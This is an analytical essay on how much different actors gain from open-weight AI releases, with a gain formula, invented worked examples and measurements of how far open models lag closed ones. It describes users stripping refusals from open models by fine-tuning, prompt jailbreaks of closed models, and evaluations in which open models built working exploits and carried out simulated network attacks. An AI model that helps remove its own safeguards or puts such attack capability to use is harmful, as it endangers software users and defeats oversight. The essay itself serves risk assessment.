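# Why the counterfactual uplift of an open-weight AI release differs by actor

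## What an open release changes, and for whom

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use. Nearly all frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, and more recently Amazon in the United States, publish open-weight models that are some months behind the frontier.

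Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the same file. People gain very different amounts from it, because some already had something better, some had nothing close, and some have no machine that can run it.

### Weights, and what it means to have them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic on it with a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means showing it trillions of fragments of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The NTIA, a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, describes weights as encoding what the model learned in training. In practice, the weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and a computer large enough to load them can run the model.

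Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. At first, people could use the model only through the company's own apps and its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. In early November, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot could block any user before it released the weights, but now it can block only those who use its service.

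An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, so that others can rebuild or properly study them. Few models are released this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads such a model gets the finished model and perhaps a technical report, but not the means to build the next one.

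### What the developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people have access to the model, and they can customise it more deeply and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take back the weights or monitor how people use them.

Taking the files off Hugging Face achieves little once people have copies they can share. Mistral AI released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central copy to delete. A developer also can't choose who uses an open model. It can attach a licence, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, but the NTIA notes that licence terms can be hard to enforce, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey them.

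Safeguards inside the model don't hold well either. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but users of an open model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on new examples. They can then give the altered model to people who could not have done that themselves. Users can also get past a closed model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, or by fine-tuning through the API if the developer allows it, but the developer may notice and can close the account.

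A developer who wants to limit harm from an open-weight model has to do most of that work before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. This fairly modest drop affects security teams as much as criminals.

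The developer's lack of control is also a large part of why people want open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same version, which is often impossible with closed models because their developers retire old ones. A government can use the model without worrying that a foreign supplier will switch it off.

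How much control the developer loses depends on the model's size. The NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A court can send an order to a data centre's owner, but there is no equivalent operator to order when a small model runs on a user's laptop.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run to date has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. The final run is also the smaller part of the computing bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs and capabilities of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released.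 The rest went on experiments, generating data and other research.

Very low published figures for training costs deserve some suspicion. In 2025 the press reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. The company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Models short of the frontier do cost much less. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the average final run of a "notable" model between 2022 and 2025 at about $18 million, and adds that the other steps can double the computing bill. A rich firm and most states could pay that, but a group of five friends could not.

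Running a finished model is a much smaller job than training one, because the computer only has to produce text and never adjusts the weights. Memory mostly determines who can do it. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one takes. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each. Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte, which brings the files down to 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for each fragment of text, so it does less arithmetic than its size suggests. But all 2.78 trillion have to stay loaded, because the next fragment may need different ones.

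The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran K3 on a single server with eight of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. AMD had its own hardware to sell. It checked only that the model loaded and gave correct answers, and made no claim about speed. For a service with many users at once, Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs, according to the cloud company Northflank. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used to train K3, but 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese report on the training, supposes that the company has several thousand high-end ones.

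*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the eight GPUs needed to run DeepSeek v3, an older and smaller open model than K3, cost about $256,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding the rest of the server. A machine for K3 probably costs more. Even so, training a frontier model costs around a thousand times as much as running a model like these.

Fine-tuning also costs far less than training from scratch, at least for models of moderate size. GMI Cloud lists an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, at $2.00 an hour, and one is enough to run Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. At that price, a hypothetical fine-tuning job that used eight H100s for three days would cost $1,152. Paying people to prepare the training examples may well cost more than renting the GPUs.

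Small models don't need a server. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of a version of DeepSeek-R1 of that size that runs on a personal computer, though it is much weaker than the full model.

Users without the hardware for the large models can also rent access to them. Once weights are public, any company with spare GPUs can offer the model to customers, which makes outside providers' machines part of its distribution system, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot itself charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that it returns. Like a closed service, a host can keep logs and refuse customers, but a refused customer can try another host or, with enough money, buy the server needed to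 run the model.

So a published model is not necessarily usable, which is the main argument of Solaiman and colleagues. An actor's absorption of a release is the share of the model's capability that the actor can use, given its skill, hardware, money and time.

### Public floor, uplift and marginal risk

The public floor is the capability that anyone can obtain from open-weight models. It can rise but not fall, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models on a general index of capability. The gap varies by task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for the closed model Claude Opus 5.5. But on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, it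 scored 31.5, compared with 65.0 for a closed competitor.

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with a release and what it could have done without it, for as long as that difference lasts. It is specific to each actor and covers good uses as well as bad ones. People tend to leave out the next-best alternative, which is what the actor would otherwise have used. For a company that already pays for a closed model as good as K3.1 Pro, the alternative is that closed model, so the uplift is only in price, privacy and control. Someone whom every closed developer would refuse would otherwise have to use an older open model.

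Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk already posed by closed models, earlier open models and other technology. Almost everyone in the policy debate accepts the idea, and the disagreements are mostly about the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. The NTIA also compares them with open models already in circulation, which is sensible because a rule about future releases can't affect past ones. But if each release is only slightly better than the one before, none will show much marginal risk, even though the baseline may rise a lot in two years. The NTIA warns against one version of this reasoning, saying that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

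Evidence that a release was dangerous also tends to arrive late, because most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, and a release can't be undone. The existing research is often vague about its baseline, too. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They conclude that those studies can't show on their own that open models made things worse, not that the studies were wrong. Their proposed framework starts by asking who the attackers are and what resources they have, because a lone hacker has far fewer resources than a state agency.

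### Five classes of actor

Asking what an open release changes, and for whom, is as useful for assessing benefits as for assessing harms. An actor class is a group of actors with similar resources and alternatives. Five classes cover most cases.

- Frontier developers and leading states. OpenAI is an example: it trains frontier models itself and has little use for a weaker one from somebody else.
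- Other states. Switzerland has a national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Such a state can pay for some training but not for a place at the frontier.
- Firms. A software company that needs routine code can take a cheap open model and adapt it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and all open-weight. Its customers probably care more about price than most companies do.
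- Small skilled groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A handful of competent people could afford that.
- Unskilled individuals, meaning people without technical training in the task at hand. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to sit on the handset.

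The classes sort actors by what they could do before and after a release, not by what they intend, so every class contains both well-meaning and hostile members. The Firefox result is useful both to a criminal gang and to browser maintainers who must decide how fast to ship a fix. A leading state has both a health service and an intelligence service. Among individuals, the ease that helps the farmer also helps teenagers who use a ready-made app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, a misuse that Solaiman and colleagues document.

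What actors in one class gain from a release also depends on what actors in other classes do with the model. The farmer and the teenager didn't set up a model themselves; somebody with more skill built an app around one. A capable group that removes a model's safeguards, or gives it a simple interface, can make it more useful to many people who could have done neither.

An open release is pre-emption for actors who would soon have obtained what it provides anyway, and floor-raising for actors who would otherwise have gone without it for a long time. Because the same release can be both, an overall verdict on it needs some way of weighing these groups against each other.

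## How to work out one actor's gain

A first estimate of what one actor gains from an open release needs only three numbers: how capable the model is, how much of that capability the actor can use, and what the actor would have had otherwise. Call the release's capability R and the actor's absorption a, which is a share between 0 and 1. B is the capability that the next-best alternative gives this actor. At any given time, the gain is

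U = max(0, a × R − B)

Here a × R is what the actor gets out of the new model, and subtracting B gives the improvement. The "max" takes the larger of zero and that difference, because an actor who already has something better doesn't have to use a weaker model and so loses nothing when one comes out.

B is easy to overestimate. It is what the old model gives a particular person, which may be far below the model's benchmark score. Someone who can use only a third of a new model's capability can probably use only about a third of an old one's.

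The gain lasts until the alternative catches up, perhaps because another developer publishes a similar model or the actor finishes training its own. The total uplift is the sum of the monthly gains until then. It is measured in capability-months, each of which is one extra point of capability for one month. The total depends as much on how long the gain lasts as on its size.

### An example with invented numbers

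The numbers in this example are invented. A developer publishes a model with a capability of 60 when the best older open model is at 45. A frontier laboratory has its own model at 75. A state agency has a national model that gives it 50. A firm pays for a closed model at 70 but can use nine-tenths of any model's capability, so it gets 63. Without the new release, a small skilled group and a novice would both use the older open model.

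| Actor (invented figures) | a | a × R | B | Gain | Months | Capability-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 1.0 | 60 | 75 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Firm with a closed model | 0.9 | 54 | 63 | 0 | – | 0 |
| State agency | 0.95 | 57 | 50 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Skilled group | 0.8 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Novice | 0.3 | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 |

The agency's gain ends after four months, when its own next model is ready. The group's and the novice's gains last six months, until another developer publishes an equally good open model. The table assumes that each alternative stays at the same capability until then and catches up all at once. If the alternatives improved steadily instead, every total would halve, and the skilled group's would be 36 capability-months.

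The agency and the novice gain almost the same amount, for different reasons. The agency can use nearly all of the model's capability but already had something close to it, while the novice had very little before and still can't do much with the new model.

The firm gains no capability, but it may switch to the open model anyway. Suppose its closed model costs $40,000 a month and it could do its routine work on the open one for $10,000. Switching would save it $30,000 a month. The formula doesn't count this, so savings need to be counted separately, in money. Control also has some value. If the closed supplier cut the firm off, the firm's next-best alternative would be the older open model, which gives it 40.5. The release would then be worth 13.5 points to the firm, more than to anyone else in the table.

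### Why the middle gains most

As actors become more capable, they can use more of a release, so a rises. B also rises, and at some point exceeds a × R. The gain is therefore small both for the weakest actors, who can't use much of the model, and for the strongest, who don't need it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made this argument about AI research in general. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Some critics replied that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves. To show this, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some attackers could do the same, perhaps including the states behind disinformation campaigns. But they object to judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers,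 because many others have less talent and computing power.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework contains early versions of B and a. "Counterfactual possession" means that an attacker would have acquired the knowledge even without publication. "Absorption and application capacity" covers whether attackers can understand the knowledge they get and how much else they need to use it. The actors who benefit most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but unable to have discovered it themselves.

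The width of this zone depends on what the developer publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable actors gain from it. If a tool takes almost no skill to use, the zone extends to people who couldn't have written any of it. Within a single publication, the ideas are most useful to experts who had nearly reached them on their own, the code to people with less skill, and the weights to people who couldn't pay for the training. At the frontier, that last group includes nearly everyone, and their gain is limited mostly by absorption.

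The middle group doesn't always gain the most. In the example, a novice with no usable alternative, perhaps because no older model works in the language they need, would gain the full 18 points, compared with 12 for the skilled group.

The same reasoning applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and might well have made a discovery itself. A small organisation with one IT person would not have made it, but may struggle to use it even after somebody else publishes it.

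### What counts as the alternative

B rises over time, even for an actor that makes no improvements of its own. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model. The performance an actor can reach, p, is a function of its spending on training compute, i, written p = f(i). The function improves as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

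Pilz and colleagues describe a capability reaching three kinds of actor in turn: large investors in computing, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and small projects. By the time individuals have it, the large investors have something better, so the hypothetical laboratory will probably stay ahead of open releases for as long as it keeps spending heavily on computing.

The paper's basic model assumes that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. The paper then relaxes this assumption, because APIs and published weights let people skip the training. A release immediately gives a small actor capabilities it would otherwise have gained later, when training became cheaper, and its uplift comes from having them sooner.

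By 2026, however, most small actors are waiting for somebody else's release, which raises the awkward question of whether B should count that release. Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker might get the knowledge anyway: discovering it, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when another researcher publishes it. They think researchers should leave out the last when deciding whether to publish, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

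The skilled group's figure of 72 capability-months is based on the assumption that another developer publishes an equally good model after six months. If every developer held back for two years, and the group had no other way to improve, the same gain of 12 would add up to 288 capability-months. The smaller figure measures the effect of one developer's decision while the others carry on as before, so a developer can fairly use it to describe what its release changed. It is weaker as a defence of releasing, because each developer would be justifying its own release by pointing to the others. A government considering a rule for all developers needs something closer to the larger figure.

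Kapoor and colleagues point out that API safeguards can fail, so B can also include closed models, even for people the developers want to keep out. A hostile group's alternative is the older open model or what it can get out of a closed one before the developer notices, whichever is better.

### Describing an actor

To estimate a and B for a real actor, an analyst has to specify who the actor is, and developers are often vague about this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers. Magic's policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the term, and a few don't describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek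 and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Makes advances that are new to the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery |
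| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Technical sophistication, infrastructure and money mostly raise absorption. Prior knowledge mostly raises B, since an expert can do a lot without any model. Money can also raise B, because it buys alternatives to the model.

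Zhang compares two invented actors that a vague policy might both label "moderately capable", to show why a single label isn't enough. One is a lone extremist with graduate training in biology, access to a university laboratory, several months to spare and almost no money. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and about a week. A release that improved only factual recall would help the criminals quite a lot, because they lack knowledge of their target, but it would do little for the biologist, who already has most of the knowledge and would want help with planning.

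Some of the tiers are based on weak evidence. Zhang bases the time horizons on how long terrorists planned their attacks and how long hackers stayed inside networks undetected, which are different phases of an operation. Few cases support the top financial tier. But the attributes themselves also work well for harmless actors. A rural clinic, for example, has a lot of domain knowledge, very little skill with AI and a small budget.

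*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scheme with four tiers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The first tier is ordinary users, who run a model as it is with software other people have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it more fully and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing comparable to a model developer's.

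These tiers rank actors by what they can do with a set of weights, so they are a rough guide to absorption but don't account for B. For example, a professional team whose company subscribes to the best closed model is in the same tier as an equally good team in a country where no closed developer offers its service, but the second team gains far more from an open release.

Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it, because further training can get more out of a model than its developer did. If R is that maximum, no actor's absorption can exceed 1, as it could if R were the score on launch day.

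### How intermediaries raise absorption

An actor's absorption can rise without the actor learning anything. Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between their tiers matters more than any one tier, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and found that others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average.

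Most repackaging is meant to make models fit on ordinary computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old, three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient or compressed formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year of the data. The paper describes such organisations as a new layer between model developers and users.

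Their figures also suggest how much hardware still limits absorption. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users have moved to very large models, while the typical download would still run on a laptop. Hardware doesn't explain all of this. Small models often suit simple jobs such as sorting text, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the model. But the gap between the average and the median is so wide that most people who download open models are probably not running the ones that make the news.

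The formula can show what an intermediary adds. Suppose a simple app built around the invented release raises the novice's absorption from 0.3 to 0.5. The novice would then get 30 points from the release, 16.5 more than the 13.5 from the old alternative. Over six months, that gain would come to 99 capability-months, which is larger than the skilled group's.

This overstates the effect if similar apps exist for the older model. With an absorption of 0.5 for both models, B rises to 22.5 and the gain falls to 7.5, or 45 capability-months. Intermediaries have also had longer to work on the older model. On release day, the new model may be so awkward to use that the novice's absorption is 0.2, which gives 12 points, less than the older model already provides. The novice then gains nothing until somebody repackages the new model. Uplift for unskilled people therefore tends to come some time after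 release, and an assessment on release day can miss it.

Repackaging has limits, particularly for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A model the size of Kimi K3 can't be compressed enough to run on a phone. An intermediary can train a much smaller model to imitate it, but the smaller model is weaker, so the novice gets a larger share of a lower R. The novice can avoid the hardware problem by renting the large model from a host.

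### From a gain in capability to harm or benefit

Uplift measures what an actor can do, but the effect on other people depends partly on how those people respond. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this in their six-step framework for assessing misuse. An analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

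The formula covers only part of this. Identifying the threat means choosing the actor, and describing the existing risk helps to determine B. The steps about defences are not part of the formula, and they can reverse the conclusion. If a release makes someone 12 points better at writing scam emails and the spam filter still catches them all, the uplift is real but the added harm is roughly zero.

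In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop already existed, but open image models let people without any skill make such pictures, and the models run on ordinary devices, so nobody can effectively stop their spread. The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024, long before an open model turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks.

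Benefits need the same analysis. A better model helps a clinic's patients only if the staff trust the model and have the drugs it recommends. Kapoor and colleagues offer no method for weighing benefits against risks, and acknowledge that their framework can't cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

### Where the formula is weakest

The formula treats capability as a single number, which is a reasonable rough approximation because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on many pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs of a second, smaller pattern, in which some models do better at working as agents than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and mathematics.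 Kimi K3.1 Pro's distance from closed models also varies by task, so it's safer to calculate the gain for a particular use from scores on that task.

Capability has no natural unit either, which is a more serious problem for a formula that multiplies and subtracts. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives an example: someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. In the invented example, the skilled group gained 12 points and the agency 7. Suppose that every 5 points doubles the useful work a model can do. The group then goes from 147 units of work to 776, and the agency from 1,024 to 2,702. Measured in units of work, the agency gains more than twice as much as the group, although the models are the same.

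Thresholds also complicate comparisons between actors. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which improves smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear suddenly once performance is high enough. If a task needs 45 points, the release lets the skilled group do it for the first time, while the agency already could. If the task needs 55, only the agency reaches the threshold, despite its smaller gain. For a specific danger or benefit, it often makes more sense to ask who crosses the threshold because of the release than to compare gains in points.

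Researchers rarely observe B. They can test a new model directly, but they have to guess what an unknown group would have done without it. Small errors in B matter because the gain is often a small difference between two large numbers. If the agency's national model gives it 53 points instead of 50, its gain falls from 7 to 4, so a 6% error in B removes more than 40% of the uplift.

Experiments with people ought to help, and some measure how well people do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people who have web search and other ordinary tools but no AI, the AI alone, and the two together, to show what the model adds and whether the person contributes anything. Several trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,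 compared people who had a model and the web with people who had only the web.

That is a reasonable way to find out what AI adds to the internet, but the web alone is the wrong baseline for a new open release, because people can already download older ones. If the invented novice could reach 8 points with the web alone, such a trial would find an uplift of 10, when the release added only 4.5. A trial of the release would also need a group given the best older open model. Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations lack systematic comparisons with existing tools and models. Studies that assume different attackers are also hard to compare, since each is, in Zhang's words, "measuring a delta against a different zero".

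Trials can also show people doing worse with a model than without it, but the formula can't give a negative gain. Its *max(0, …)* assumes that actors know which of their options is best. A novice may trust a model's confident wrong answer and drop a method that worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

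More trials would help, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that they are slow and expensive. AI systems also change too quickly for one baseline measurement to stay valid. If a trial takes a year to plan, run and publish, its baseline will probably be an alternative that people no longer use.

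## How long the gain lasts before others would have supplied it

An actor's gain from an open release ends in one of two ways. Either the actor could by then have built or bought the same capability, or somebody else has published an open model that is just as good. Call the times until these happen T_self and T_other. The gain lasts for the shorter of the two:

D = min(T_self, T_other)

An actor's gain from an open release lasts until it would have obtained the same capability by its own means (T_self) or from another open release (T_other), whichever is sooner. In practice it is usually clear which is sooner. A firm that can already buy a better closed model has a T_self of zero, so it gains no capability. A criminal gang will probably never train a large model, and closed developers would shut its accounts once they noticed what it was doing. Its T_self may be many years, so the length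 of its gain depends on T_other. For a state with its own AI programme, either could be sooner. If its next model is eleven months away and a rival open release is five months away (both figures invented), its gain lasts five months.

A rival release ends the gain only for people who can run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Someone who has only a gaming PC and doesn't want a hosting company to see their requests may have to wait for one of those small models, even if many larger ones come out first.

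### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have mostly measured the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one, which is slightly different from T_other.

Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, a general measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Earlier flagship releases were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they came out. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

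Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and averages it over a period instead of picking a day. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had found an average of three months, or 7 points.

The most detailed measurements for a dangerous skill come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers the open models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek.

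AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest suit someone with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released five months before it.

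AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on these results because it had only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. None of the networks had active defenders, as a well-protected company would. Overall, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

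The open models arrived later but cost much less to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices, so real costs may vary. Still, a group that could pay for a few attempts with a closed model may not have been able to pay for thousands. If the job needs thousands, the group's T_self lasts until the price falls, even if the capability has been on sale for months.

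Later measurements of hacking ability give similar lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber skills and found in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones, Moonshot's model matched a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability anyone can download has increased.

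### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the skill tested. The shorter figures are for general capability, and open models seem to be further behind on some specific skills. For example, they trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

The result also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days in 29 days, although neither of the models involved changed. An open model looks best on the day it is released and worst just before the next release. Epoch AI's averages fall between the two.

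Researchers also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. A lag measured from that announcement will be longer than one measured from when the public could first use an equally capable model.

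A model can also cross a capability threshold without matching the score of the first model that crossed it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. That gap is shorter than Barry's six to seven months, but both findings may well be right, because one concerns crossing a threshold and the other concerns matching a score.

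Some biases are hard to quantify. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Tuning a model towards public benchmarks has the opposite effect, because it raises the model's scores above what its everyday performance would justify.

I would be wary of extrapolating any of these trends.

Dborin's *Prediction* used the same kind of look-back measurement to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's figures, the best open model was 31 points behind the best closed one on that date.

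### The wait for the next equal release

None of these figures measures T_other. Suppose a closed model reaches some level in January, an open model reaches it in May, and a second open model reaches it in June. The lag between closed and open models is four months, but people who rely on open models gained only one month from the May release, because the June model would have given them the same capability. If the second open model had come out the following January instead, the lag would still be four months, but the gain would have lasted eight.

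The scores Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis allow a rough estimate of T_other. The table below lists five open models from that data, each scoring higher than the one before.

| Open-weight model | Release date | Score | Range of uncertainty | Days until the next model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 | 129 |
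| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | – |

The waits average about 82 days, but these are upper limits because another open model may have caught up sooner. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's closed model o3 had reached DeepSeek-V3.2's score by April 2025, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2 was released, while Kimi K2.5 overtook DeepSeek-V3.2 within 57 days of that release. The scores are close together and uncertain, so either figure could be off by a good deal, but probably not by enough to make them equal.

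T_other can also be zero. When Amazon published Ergo, K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had been available for 27 days and scored 14 points higher on Raschka's index. Ergo added capability only for users who had ruled out Chinese models or needed something Ergo does better.

The best open model for hacking has changed quickly as well. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open model as of June 2026. It found Kimi K3, released the following month, more capable at hacking.

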